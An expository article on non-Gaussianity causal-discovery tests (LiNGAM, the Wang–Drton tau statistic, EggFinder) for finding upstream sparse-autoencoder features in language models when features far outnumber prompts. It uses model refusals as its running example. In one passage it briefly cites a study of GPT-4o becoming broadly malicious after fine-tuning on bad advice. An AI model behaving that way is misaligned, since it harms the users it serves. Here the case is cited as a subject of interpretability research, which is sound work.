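# Finding upstream features in a neural network with non-Gaussianity tests when prompts are few

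## Features, prompts and the search for upstream causes

Non-Gaussianity tests for exogenous variables use the shape of a variable's distribution to check whether any other measured variable influences it. They belong to causal discovery, the branch of statistics that infers causes from observational data. A distribution is non-Gaussian if it departs from the normal bell curve. One of these tests is designed for data with far more variables than observations, such as measurements of thousands of genes from a few samples.

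Research on the inner workings of language models produces similar tables, with far more columns than rows. Suppose an investigator has recorded 16,384 internal features of a model on 100 prompts. The model refused to answer some of the prompts, and the investigator wants to know which features set the refusals in motion. The table has a row for each prompt and a column for each feature, and all the data are observational. Whether a non-Gaussianity test could identify features worth investigating depends first on what a feature is and what "set in motion" means.

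### What a feature is

A transformer, the standard design for language models, turns each token (a word or a piece of one) in a prompt into a vector of numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the computation as a recursion in which a(0) is the input, layer l computes a(l) = f_l(a(l − 1)), and the last activation is the output. As Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a layer typically has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to a running vector called the residual stream. Within one pass, nothing flows from a later layer to an earlier one, so the network's connections form a causal graph that runs from prompt to output.

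Single entries of an activation vector make poor units of analysis, because one entry often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that re-expresses the vector in more convenient units. It takes an activation vector h and computes

z = σ(Wh + b),

where W is a matrix with one row per feature, b is a vector of offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. One common choice of σ keeps an entry only if it exceeds a learned threshold, and another keeps only the k largest entries. A second matrix then turns z back into an approximation of h. Training pulls that approximation towards h while it holds down the number of non-zero entries in z. Each entry of z is a feature. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as a pair of directions: the one in W that determines when it is active,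 and the one in the second matrix along which it adds to the residual stream. Setting a feature to zero therefore amounts to subtracting its value times the second direction.

An SAE produces a new z at every token, so getting one number per feature per prompt requires a choice of how to summarize the values. To classify toxic text, the Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, checked whether a feature's maximum over all tokens was above zero. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, averaged over the tokens of the model's reply, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used the last token. The choice matters for causal analysis because a maximum can take a feature's value from the third token of one prompt and the fortieth token of the next, and nothing at the fortieth token can have influenced the third.

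### Many features, few prompts

A dictionary of 16,384 features is at the small end of current practice. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models in widths of 16k and 256k, and for four layers of each model in widths up to a million. In the release's model card *gemma scope 2 4b it*, Google recommends 64k or 256k for general use. The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* have between 32k and 128k features per layer. For Qwen3-8B, the release covers 36 layers at 64k features each, more than 2.3 million in total. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but reproduce an MLP's output from its input. Each transcoder has 163,840 features.

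Prompt sets are much smaller than feature sets. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied why OpenAI's GPT-4o became broadly malicious after training on bad advice in a narrow area. They ranked 2.1 million features, about 48,000 per prompt, by how much each one's average activation had risen on 44 prompts. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used 20 introspective questions and 20 practical requests, with SAEs of 16k to 65k features. They sampled up to 100 replies to each prompt, but replies to the same prompt resemble one another, so 4,000 replies carry less information than 4,000 separate prompts would.

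Even a large set of prompts can also leave few for each comparison. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, set aside 1,755 prompts for evaluation and grouped them by task, answer and length, so that differences within a group would not just reflect a different answer. No group had more than eleven prompts. The Qwen Team's toxicity study used a relatively large set of 4,000 labelled examples per language to find features, but even its smaller dictionary has eight features for every example. A tenth of those examples gave about 99% of the classification performance, so there is little reason to collect more for that task.

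When the number of features p is much larger than the number of prompts n, familiar methods fail. With 100 prompts, the mean-centered features span at most 99 dimensions, so a regression on any 99 linearly independent features reproduces every other feature exactly, whether or not any of the 99 is a cause. Some methods require n to be larger than p. For example, Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, adapts a procedure for limiting false discoveries to SAE features. Because the procedure needs more prompts than features, it can only run on a reduced dictionary, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that the reduction may remove rare features that matter.

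### Structural equations and exogenous variables

Causal discovery needs a model of how the columns of the table depend on one another. The simplest is a set of linear structural equations,

x = Bx + e.

Here x holds the p features on one prompt, each with its mean subtracted. The entry of B in row i and column j is the direct influence of feature j on feature i, and e holds the disturbances, the parts of the features that their measured causes do not account for. These influences form a graph with an arrow from j to i wherever that entry is not zero. If no chain of arrows returns to its starting point, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, and the variables can be listed so that every cause comes before its effects. An exogenous variable has no incoming arrows, so its row of B is all zeros and it equals its disturbance.

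Three features in a chain are enough to see how this works:

x₁ = e₁
x₂ = 0.8x₁ + e₂
x₃ = 0.5x₂ + e₃

Substitution gives x₂ = 0.8e₁ + e₂ and x₃ = 0.4e₁ + 0.5e₂ + e₃. Only x₁ is a single disturbance, and the other two are mixtures. If the disturbances are independent and non-Gaussian, mixing them leaves traces in the data that the tests use.

If we delete x₁ from the table, x₂ loses its only measured cause. The sum 0.8e₁ + e₂ becomes its disturbance, and x₂ counts as exogenous, although nothing in the system has changed. Exogeneity is always relative to the set of measured variables. This matters in a language model because the prompt causes every internal feature, so none is exogenous in an absolute sense. A feature of layer 12 may be exogenous in a table that starts at layer 12 and stop being exogenous when the investigator adds layer 11.

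When a table covers only one layer at one token, none of its features influences another, because the SAE computes them all in parallel from the same h. In a correct graph, every feature would therefore be exogenous. Searching for upstream features is meaningful only when the table covers several layers or token positions, which increases p further.

The disturbances also need careful interpretation, because a trained network adds no random noise of its own when it processes a prompt. When *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) fits equations of this form to SAE features, it therefore treats the disturbances as errors of a linear approximation rather than as exogenous noise.

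### Exogenous, upstream, driver

Saying that a feature "sets a behaviour in motion" could mean any of three things. A feature is exogenous if no other measured feature influences it. It is upstream of the behaviour if some causal path inside the network leads from it to the output. It is a driver if, in addition, altering it changes the behaviour.

An invented example shows how exogenous features, upstream features and drivers can differ. Suppose feature A, in an early layer, is active on names of poisons. It feeds feature B in a middle layer, active on harmful requests, which feeds feature C in a late layer, active just before an apology. Feature D, also in an early layer, is active on text in capital letters and has no effect on refusal. A and D are exogenous, while A, B and C are upstream of the refusal. Experiments are needed to determine which of those three are drivers. Altering B might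 stop the refusals, while removing A might do nothing because several other early features also feed B.

A perfect test of exogeneity, applied to this table, would return A and D. One of these plays no part in the behaviour, and the test would leave out B, which is very likely the feature the investigator wanted. Even a perfect result is therefore a list of starting points. To turn it into a list of drivers, the investigator would still have to show that a path runs from each feature to the behaviour, and that changing the feature changes the behaviour.

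### Observing and intervening

Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate why causal claims need a different kind of evidence. If a layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This finding is equally compatible with the layer producing the refusal and with a concept in an earlier layer influencing both the activations and the refusal. To separate these possibilities, someone has to set the activations to a chosen value, leave the rest of the computation intact and see whether the refusal rate changes. Causal notation uses "do" for this kind of intervention, as in do(z = 0), to distinguish it from observing that z is zero.

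Guo and colleagues describe a case where the two kinds of evidence disagree. Gemma-2-9B had to continue the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and they ranked its features for the task with an importance statistic computed from recorded activations and outputs. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while setting the 23rd-ranked feature to zero raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after the fact, but their aggregate results show a similar disagreement. Across four models, predictions from a linear regression on recorded activations matched the sign of the real effect in 17 to 35% of single-feature removals, compared with 91 to 97% for predictions from gradients. The regression scored below 50% partly because a prediction of zero counted as a miss, and many of the features were never active at the one token position the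 regression used.

The standard intervention is activation patching, which replaces an internal value during a run and measures the change in output. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, shows the procedure:

1. Run a clean prompt, "The number of a's in apple is", and save the internal states.
2. Run a corrupted prompt that asks about the letter p instead, and record how far the model now favours the clean prompt's answer.
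3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer and one token position substitute the saved clean state, and let the later layers recompute.
4. Divide the improvement by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs. A value of 1 means that this one state restores the clean behaviour completely, and 0 means that it restores nothing.

The same procedure works for a single SAE feature, with its value from another prompt, or zero, as the replacement.

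The drawback of exact patching, as *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) explains, is that it needs a separate intervention for every component on every prompt. For 16,384 features and 100 prompts, that is about 1.6 million runs, or fewer if the replacement is zero, since zeroing an inactive feature changes nothing. Attribution patching uses a derivative to estimate each effect without these reruns. Let F(t) be the output measure when each component i has moved a fraction tᵢ of the way from its original value to its replacement. Exact patching measures F with tᵢ = 1 and all other fractions at zero, then subtracts F(0). Attribution patching takes the derivative of F with respect to tᵢ at t = 0. A single backward pass, the gradient computation used in training, gives this derivative for every component at once. Including the runs that collect the activations,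 *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) counts two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch from a slope, so it misses curvature, and the resulting errors can be concentrated in a few components. In one GPT-2 experiment in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, four components accounted for 80% of the error. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) predicts the largest errors where second-order terms dominate the effect of the patch, so the method's reliability varies with the model and the task.

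### The case for a test on recorded activations

An observational test needs only the table of activations, with no backward pass, corrupted prompts or choice of replacement values. It could even run on activations that someone else saved from a model that is no longer accessible. Yin and colleagues defend their observational method on the grounds that intervention-based methods that test connections one at a time need an experiment for every candidate connection, and 16,384 features form 134 million pairs.

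Saving computation is a weaker reason to use an observational test when the investigator has access to the model and cares only about each feature's effect on the output, because attribution patching already estimates that effect with 100 backward passes. An observational test is more useful for working out which features influence which others, and for studying behaviours that have no convenient gradient, such as those judged by a grader reading a page of generated text. It fits best as the first step of a longer procedure. Wang and colleagues used the difference in average activation to cut 2.1 million features to 1,000 candidates. They then steered the model with each candidate, adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, and ended with the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. A non-Gaussianity score would be an alternative to the difference in averages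 for choosing the 1,000 candidates.

Guo and colleagues prove that recorded activations and outputs do not in general determine even the sign of an intervention's effect, because two networks can agree on every observed prompt and respond differently to a push in a direction those prompts did not cover. Inferring the effect from recordings therefore requires assumptions about the possible responses that are strong enough to exclude such pairs. Non-Gaussianity tests assume linear equations and independent non-Gaussian disturbances. Their usefulness to an investigator with 100 prompts depends on whether they still work when there are more features than prompts (p > n), whether SAE features come close enough to meeting the assumptions, and whether the resulting ranking predicts the effects of interventions.

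## How non-Gaussian noise shows which variable comes first

Suppose two features rise and fall together across the prompts, and one influences the other. Their correlation cannot show which is the cause, because it is the same whichever feature comes first. Regression cannot show this either, because it works equally well with either feature as the predictor.

### What the covariances leave open

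If x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = 2x₁ + e₂, where the disturbances e₁ and e₂ are independent with variance 1, then x₁ has variance 1, x₂ has variance 5, and their covariance is 2. A model in which x₂ causes x₁ gives the same variances and covariance if x₂ has variance 5 and x₁ = 0.4x₂ + e, where e has variance 0.2 and is uncorrelated with x₂. A method that uses only these numbers therefore has no basis for preferring one direction, as Shimizu, Hyvärinen and colleagues (2005) point out in *Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA*. If the disturbances are Gaussian, more data will not help, because the means and covariances then determine the whole joint distribution.

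The ambiguity matters when someone wants to intervene. In the previous section's chain, x₁ → x₂ → x₃, raising x₁ by one unit raises x₃ by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) shows that with Gaussian disturbances, the graphs x₁ ← x₂ → x₃ and x₁ ← x₂ ← x₃ fit such data as well as the chain does. In both, changing x₁ has no effect on x₃.

Ni describes a result showing that, even with Gaussian disturbances, the graph is identifiable if all the disturbances have the same variance. In the two-variable example, the disturbances both have variance 1 in the true model but variances of 5 and 0.2 in the reversed model, so knowing that the variances are equal would rule out the reversed model. But whether variances are equal depends on the units of measurement, unlike the shape of a distribution. The units of an SAE feature are partly a convention, because doubling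 a feature's values and halving its output direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

### Two sums that share an ingredient

In this example, both disturbances are uniformly distributed between −1.73 and 1.73, so each has a variance of 1. Regressing x₂ on x₁, the causal direction, leaves the residual e₂. This residual is independent of x₁, meaning that knowing x₁ gives no information about e₂.

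Regressing x₁ on x₂ gives a slope of 0.4 and the residual

x₁ − 0.4x₂ = 0.2e₁ − 0.4e₂.

The residual's covariance with x₂ = 2e₁ + e₂ is 0.2 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0, because least squares always produces a residual uncorrelated with the predictor. But the two are dependent. x₂ reaches its maximum of about 5.20 only when both disturbances are at their maximum of 1.73, and the residual must then be −0.35. When x₂ is 0, the residual can lie anywhere between −0.87 and 0.87. Knowing x₂ therefore narrows the residual's possible range, which never happens in the causal direction.

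The Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which Georges Darmois and V. P. Skitovich proved independently in 1953, generalizes this. If two weighted sums of the same independent random variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian. *AdaPS-LiNGAM* (Yanashima, Kanamori and Suzuki, 2026) also gives the more useful contrapositive, that two sums are dependent if they share even one non-Gaussian variable.

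In the wrong direction, the predictor and the residual share both e₁ and e₂, so they are dependent unless both disturbances are Gaussian. If both are Gaussian, zero covariance implies independence, so testing for independence can't distinguish the two directions. Ni warns that disturbances close to Gaussian can carry little information about direction in a finite sample.

### LiNGAM and independent component analysis

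The linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, or LiNGAM, extends this reasoning from two variables to any number. In *Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA*, Shimizu and colleagues set out its assumptions:

1. The variables have a causal order in which no later variable influences an earlier one.
2. Each variable is a linear function of earlier variables plus its own disturbance.
3. The disturbances are independent of one another.
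4. Each disturbance is continuous and non-Gaussian, with a variance above zero.

The third assumption rules out hidden common causes, since an unmeasured influence on two variables would make their disturbances dependent. The fourth is slightly stronger than necessary. *Causal discovery under mean independence and linearity* (Mesters, Ribot and colleagues, 2026) notes that the general identification result allows one disturbance to be Gaussian.

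Under these assumptions the equations x = Bx + e have the solution

x = (I − B)⁻¹e,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every observed variable is thus a weighted sum of independent non-Gaussian disturbances. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for undoing mixtures of this kind, such as recordings from several microphones that each pick up several voices. It searches for a matrix W that turns the observed variables back into independent components. In a LiNGAM, W should equal I − B, so finding W reveals every arrow and its strength.

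ICA alone leaves the order and scale of the components undetermined. For x₂ = 2x₁ + e₂, the correct W has rows (1, 0) and (−2, 1), because e₁ = x₁ and e₂ = x₂ − 2x₁. ICA might instead return the rows (−6, 3) and (5, 0), which are the same components in the opposite order, multiplied by 3 and 5. Shimizu and colleagues use the causal model to resolve both ambiguities. With exact estimates, only one ordering of the rows has no zero on the diagonal, and here it puts (5, 0) first. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry then recovers (1, 0) and (−2, 1). Subtracting this matrix from I leaves one non-zero entry, the 2 in the second row and first column, which is the effect of x₁ on x₂.

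This procedure needs many more observations than variables, which rules out a table of 16,384 features and 100 prompts. Some violations of the assumptions are detectable, for instance when no ordering of the variables makes the estimated B even roughly acyclic, or when the recovered components are dependent. But Shimizu and colleagues say that no amount of observational data can fully confirm the assumptions, and they recommend LiNGAM as a source of "educated guesses" to verify by experiment.

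### A criterion for one exogenous variable

An investigator who only wants starting points does not need the whole of B. Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues (2011), in *DirectLiNGAM*, give a criterion that applies to one variable at a time. For a candidate xⱼ, regress every other variable xᵢ on it and form the residual

rᵢ = xᵢ − [cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) / var(xⱼ)] xⱼ.

Under the LiNGAM assumptions, xⱼ is exogenous if and only if it is independent of every one of these residuals.

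The proof has two parts. If xⱼ is exogenous, it equals its own disturbance eⱼ. Any other variable is some multiple of eⱼ plus a sum of other disturbances. Regressing that variable on xⱼ removes exactly that multiple, so the residual is independent of xⱼ. If xⱼ is not exogenous, it must be correlated with at least one of its direct causes. That cause does not contain eⱼ, but regressing it on xⱼ subtracts a multiple of xⱼ, which introduces eⱼ into the residual. The residual and xⱼ then both contain the non-Gaussian eⱼ, so they are dependent by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem.

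The chain from the previous section shows why the criterion has to cover every other variable. Regressing x₂ and x₃ on x₁ leaves e₂ and 0.5e₂ + e₃, neither of which contains e₁, so x₁ passes both comparisons. Regressing x₃ on x₂ leaves e₃, which is independent of x₂, so x₂ passes that comparison. It fails only when x₁ is regressed on x₂. If each disturbance has variance 1, that regression leaves 0.61e₁ − 0.49e₂, which depends on x₂. If x₁ were missing from the table, x₂ would pass every comparison.

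One failed comparison is therefore enough to disqualify a candidate, but passing one is only weak evidence that the candidate is exogenous. Two unrelated features pass in both directions, because regressing one on the other changes nothing. In a table of 16,384 features, most comparisons are probably uninformative in this way, and only the few with features upstream of the candidate could show that it is not exogenous.

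DirectLiNGAM then removes the chosen variable's influence from the others and repeats the search. Yanashima and colleagues prove that when there are fewer observations than variables, this repetition fails before it has ordered all the variables.

### A statistic built from averages

Applying the criterion requires a measure of dependence that goes beyond correlation. Shimizu and colleagues used an estimate of mutual information, a quantity that is zero only when two variables are independent, and added it up over all the residuals. Wang and Drton (2018), in *High Dimensional Causal Discovery Under Non-Gaussianity*, considered that calculation burdensome and proposed a statistic that needs only averages of products. For a candidate cause v and another variable u, both with mean zero, one version is

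τ(v→u) = E(v³u)E(v²) − E(v⁴)E(uv),

where E stands for the average over the whole population.

The test compares two estimates of the same slope. If v influences u with strength b and nothing else connects them, the ordinary least-squares slope E(uv)/E(v²) equals b. The ratio E(v³u)/E(v⁴), which gives extreme values of v more weight, also equals b. Setting the two ratios equal and multiplying out the denominators gives τ = 0. If u influences v instead, the two estimates generally differ.

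If r is the residual of u after regression on v, then τ(v→u) also equals E(v²)E(v³r). Least squares makes r uncorrelated with v, and τ tests whether r is also uncorrelated with v³.

To see how this works, take x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = bx₁ + e₂, and let both disturbances have mean 0, variance 1 and fourth moment m, meaning that E(e₁⁴) = E(e₂⁴) = m. With x₁ as the candidate cause, the four averages are

E(x₁³x₂) = bm, E(x₁²) = 1, E(x₁⁴) = m, E(x₁x₂) = b,

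and so

τ(x₁→x₂) = bm − mb = 0.

With x₂ as the candidate cause, expand the powers of be₁ + e₂. Any term that contains a disturbance to the first power averages to zero, which leaves

E(x₂³x₁) = b³m + 3b
E(x₂²) = b² + 1
E(x₂⁴) = b⁴m + 6b² + m
E(x₁x₂) = b.

Therefore

τ(x₂→x₁) = (b³m + 3b)(b² + 1) − b(b⁴m + 6b² + m) = b(b² − 1)(m − 3).

A uniform disturbance has m = 1.8, so with b = 2 the result is 2 × 3 × (−1.2) = −7.2. The two underlying slope estimates are 0.40 and 0.37. We can identify x₁ as the cause because its τ is zero and the other τ is not. The sign of the result does not indicate the causal direction, because a double-exponential disturbance, which has heavier tails than the normal curve and m = 6, gives +18 with the same b.

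Wang and Drton also define τ for other powers. The cubic version replaces v³ and v⁴ with v² and v³, and it detects skewness. It is zero in both directions when the disturbances are symmetric, so Wang and Drton recommend the fourth-power version unless the disturbances are certain to be asymmetric. The cubic version is a reasonable candidate for SAE features because they are usually zero or positive, and therefore asymmetric.

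### Two blind spots

The product b(b² − 1)(m − 3) is correctly zero when b = 0, because x₁ then has no influence on x₂. It is also zero in two cases where x₁ does influence x₂.

One is m = 3, the fourth moment of a Gaussian with variance 1. If the disturbances are Gaussian, no method based on the shape of the distribution could do better. But a non-Gaussian distribution can also have a fourth moment of 3, and τ misses those cases too, although a full test of independence would eventually detect them.

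The other blind spot, b = 1 or b = −1, occurs even when the noise is non-Gaussian. With b = 1, x₂ = e₁ + e₂ and the residual in the wrong direction is (e₁ − e₂)/2. Since the disturbances have the same distribution, exchanging them leaves x₂ unchanged and flips the sign of the residual. Positive and negative residuals are therefore equally likely at every value of x₂, so the residual's average is always zero. Its spread still depends on x₂. With uniform disturbances, for example, when x₂ is near its maximum, e₁ and e₂ must be nearly equal, so the residual is close to zero.

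Mesters and colleagues show why τ cannot detect this dependence. They prove that the mean of the residual does not depend on the predictor exactly when the true mean of u given v is linear in v, and in that case τ is zero. A measure that compares squares does detect the dependence. For uniform disturbances and b = 1, the covariance between the squared predictor and the squared residual is 0 in the causal direction and −0.6 in the reverse direction.

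Ignoring the spread also has an advantage when disturbances share their volatility, so that both are large on some observations and small on others. In an example from Mesters and colleagues with b = 1, the comparison of squares gives 0.81 in the causal direction and 0.28 in the wrong one, so a method that looks for the smaller value picks the wrong cause even with unlimited data. Because τ does not respond to this kind of dependence, it stays at zero in the causal direction. It would still be useless at b = 1, where it is zero in both directions, but at b = 2 it would separate them correctly. Shared volatility does occur in practice. Mesters and colleagues tested the disturbances that DirectLiNGAM had estimated from monthly oil-market data and rejected independence (p = 0.024).

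The value b = 1 is special only because the two disturbances are alike. Wang and Drton's general formula gives, for this pair,

τ(x₂→x₁) = b(b²η₁σ₂² − η₂σ₁²),

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the disturbances and η₁ and η₂ are the amounts by which their fourth moments exceed those of Gaussians with the same variances. When the disturbances have the same shape but different variances, the blind spot falls where x₁ and e₂ contribute equally to the variance of x₂, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71 between x₁ and x₂. When one disturbance has heavier tails than a Gaussian and the other has lighter tails, η₁ and η₂ have opposite signs and there is no blind spot at all. If just one disturbance is Gaussian, one of the two terms disappears and the other remains, so τ still works.

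### What "generic" means

Wang and Drton's theorem covers any number of variables and allows for adjustment by regression on other variables. Without adjustment, τ(v→u) is zero for every u if v is exogenous. If u is a direct cause of v, and its effects on v along different paths do not cancel out, then τ(v→u) is non-zero for generic moments of the disturbances. Generic means that the exceptions have measure zero, just as a line in a plane has no area.

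In the worked example, the exceptions are the lines b = 0, b = 1, b = −1 and m = 3 in the plane with axes b and m. A point chosen at random from the plane has probability zero of landing on any of them. The proof uses the same fact in more dimensions. For fixed coefficients and variances, τ is a polynomial in the higher moments of the disturbances, and a polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero. Wang and Drton therefore only needed to find one choice of moments for which τ is not zero.

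A guarantee for "generic" parameters assumes that nothing pushes them towards the exceptions. This may not hold in a trained network, whose parameters are not chosen at random. In a transformer, for example, the residual stream carries vectors forward by addition, so a feature that persists from one layer to the next could easily have a coefficient close to 1. That alone would not produce a blind spot, because the later layer would also have to contribute as much variance as the earlier one.

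A second limitation is that parameters close to an exceptional line give a τ that a small sample cannot distinguish from zero. The value −7.2 makes detection look easier than it is, because τ depends on scale, and doubling v multiplies it by 32. If x₁ and x₂ are both rescaled to variance 1, −7.2 becomes −0.13. With 100 observations, the sampling error of τ in the causal direction is about 0.035, so the difference would usually be visible. With b = 1.1 instead of 2, the rescaled τ in the wrong direction is −0.04, which is smaller in magnitude than the sampling error of about 0.05.

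These figures are for a single pair, but Wang and Drton judge a candidate by its largest absolute τ across the other variables. For an exogenous feature with a uniform distribution and 100 prompts, each comparison with an unrelated feature has a sampling error of about 0.08. Over 16,383 independent comparisons, the largest absolute value would be around 0.3 by chance, more than twice the size of the −0.13 that identifies x₂ as an effect.

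## Picking out exogenous variables without learning the whole graph

Comparing variables in pairs, as τ does, produces many false alarms in a large table. *Finding Exogenous Variables in Data with Many More Variables than Observations* (Shimizu, Washio and colleagues, 2009) proposes an algorithm called EggFinder, short for "exogenous generating variable finder". EggFinder first scores each variable on its own by how far its distribution is from Gaussian, and takes the highest-scoring variable as exogenous. It then removes every variable correlated with that one and searches again among the rest. It never estimates the matrix B, so it can run when there are far more variables than observations.

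### Scoring one variable

EggFinder first standardizes each variable to mean 0 and variance 1. The non-Gaussianity score is then

J(x) = [E G(x) − E G(z)]², with G(x) = −exp(−x²/2),

where z is a standard Gaussian variable. In practice, sample averages replace the expectations.

exp(−x²/2) is 1 at x = 0 and almost 0 beyond x = ±3, so its average measures how much of the distribution lies close to the mean. This average is 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 for a Gaussian variable, 0.758 for a double-exponential variable, which has a sharp peak, and 0.663 for a uniform one. Squaring the differences from 0.707 gives J = 0.0026 for the double exponential and J = 0.0019 for the uniform.

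G(x) = x⁴ would be a simpler choice, but it is very sensitive to outliers. It makes J the square of the excess kurtosis, the amount by which the fourth moment exceeds the Gaussian value of 3. Among 100 prompts, one value five standard deviations from the mean adds 6.25 to the average of x⁴, whereas each standardized value adds at most 0.01 to the average of exp(−x²/2). Aapo Hyvarinen, who derived the approximation of entropy behind J, describes it as more exact and more robust than the older polynomial approximations.

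J is zero for every Gaussian variable, but a J near zero does not mean that a variable is Gaussian. In *On the Estimation of Entropy in the FastICA Algorithm*, Issoglio, Smith and Voss (2018) drew points from a two-dimensional normal distribution, removed those in a set of parallel bands, and searched for the least Gaussian direction. FastICA, a popular algorithm that maximizes scores like J, returned a direction in which the bands were invisible, but a search using a slower estimate of entropy found them.

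An even simpler case is a variable that is 0 on 58% of observations and either 1.54 or −1.54, equally often, on the rest. This variable is clearly not Gaussian, but its average of exp(−x²/2) is 0.708, so J is practically zero. EggFinder would rank it with the Gaussian variables even if it were exogenous. Features that are zero on nearly all prompts cause further problems for J.

With 100 observations, the average of exp(−x²/2) for a standardized Gaussian variable has a sampling error of about 0.012. Among 16,384 independent Gaussian variables, the largest error would be about 0.05, which corresponds to J = 0.0025. The true J of a double-exponential variable is only slightly higher, so only features with a considerably higher J would stand out reliably at this sample size.

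### Why downstream variables score lower

In a linear model, a variable with causes in the table is a mixture of several disturbances, and mixtures of independent variables tend to look more Gaussian than their ingredients. For excess kurtosis we can show this exactly. Suppose y = w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ, where the s are independent with variance 1 and the squared weights add up to 1. Then

kurt(y) = w₁⁴ kurt(s₁) + … + wₖ⁴ kurt(sₖ).

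When y mixes two or more ingredients, the fourth powers of the weights add up to less than 1, so the excess kurtosis of y is closer to zero than the most extreme excess kurtosis among its ingredients.

For the G that EggFinder uses, it is only a conjecture that the highest-scoring combination of the observed variables is always a single disturbance. Shimizu and colleagues assume that this holds for most reasonable distributions. It fails for the three-valued variable above, because the sum of two independent copies has a higher J than either copy, but both scores are too small to matter in practice.

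Even if the conjecture holds, an effect can score as more non-Gaussian than its cause when the effect's own disturbance is very non-Gaussian. EggFinder therefore assumes that exogenous variables are more non-Gaussian than the disturbances of all the other variables, which LiNGAM does not require. Like LiNGAM, it also assumes that exogenous variables are non-Gaussian.

Shimizu and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a disturbance is usually the sum of many small unmeasured influences, so it should be fairly close to Gaussian. Sogawa's doctoral thesis, *Techniques for Estimating Variable Relations from Small Samples* (2013), adds that these influences need not share one distribution. They only have to satisfy Lindeberg's condition, which roughly means that none of them dominates the variance of the sum. It is less clear why the assumption should hold in a language model, where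 the disturbances are errors of a linear approximation and need not be sums of many small independent parts.

When the assumption fails, EggFinder can pick an effect instead of its cause, even with unlimited data. For example, let x₁ be uniform and x₂ = 0.2x₁ + e₂, where e₂ is double-exponential and both x₁ and e₂ have variance 1. Then J is 0.0019 for x₁ and 0.0022 for x₂, so EggFinder picks x₂. If the coefficient is 0.5 instead, J for x₂ drops to 0.0009 and EggFinder correctly picks x₁, although e₂ is still less Gaussian than x₁. The assumption is therefore stricter than necessary, and the risk is greatest for variables whose measured causes explain little of their variation.

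### The algorithm step by step

EggFinder starts with all the variables in a pool and an empty list of candidates.

1. Compute J for every variable in the pool.
2. Move the variable with the highest J to the list of candidates.
3. Test whether each remaining variable is correlated with a candidate, and remove those that are.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the pool is empty.

Sogawa, Shimizu and colleagues (2009), in *Identification of exogenously expressed genes by applying independent component analysis*, give the details of the correlation test. For a sample correlation r, they compute

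t = |r|√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

and convert it to a p-value with the usual formula for Gaussian data. They then control the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among the correlations that the test declares real, at 5%. To do this, they sort the l p-values from smallest to largest, find the last position k at which the p-value is no greater than 0.05k/l, and count everything up to that position as correlated. Shimizu and colleagues acknowledge that a test designed for non-Gaussian data would be more rigorous, but they chose this one because it is faster and worked reasonably well in their simulations.

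Their own example of a causal model has three variables:

x₁ = e₁
x₂ = 1.5x₁ + e₂
x₃ = 0.8x₁ − 1.3x₂ + e₃

Substitution gives x₂ = 1.5e₁ + e₂ and x₃ = −1.15e₁ − 1.3e₂ + e₃. If all three disturbances are double-exponential with variance 1, J is 0.0026 for x₁, 0.0010 for x₂ and 0.0004 for x₃, so EggFinder picks x₁. The correlation of x₁ with x₂ is 0.83 and with x₃ is −0.57. With only 30 observations, a sample correlation of −0.57 gives |t| = 3.7 and a p-value of about 0.001, so EggFinder removes x₂ and x₃ and stops with the correct answer. It succeeds even though the disturbances are equally non-Gaussian, because mixing alone lowers the scores of x₂ and x₃.

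A wrong pick adds a false candidate and can also eliminate a true one. If sampling error had given x₂ the highest score, EggFinder would have removed x₁, the only exogenous variable, because the two are correlated.

### Why the later picks are also exogenous

Shimizu and colleagues prove two lemmas that both rely on the conjecture about J. The first is that the most non-Gaussian variable in the table is exogenous. Every variable is a mixture of disturbances, and by the conjecture no mixture scores higher than the most non-Gaussian disturbance. By assumption, that disturbance belongs to an exogenous variable, which appears in the table unmixed and therefore has the highest score.

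The second lemma covers the later rounds. Once EggFinder has found some but not all of the exogenous variables, the remaining pool consists of the variables uncorrelated with every one found so far. The most non-Gaussian variable in this pool is also exogenous. No variable in the pool can have a cause outside it, because one of the exogenous variables already found would then influence it through that cause, and the two would be correlated. The pool is therefore a smaller linear model of the same kind, and the first lemma applies to it.

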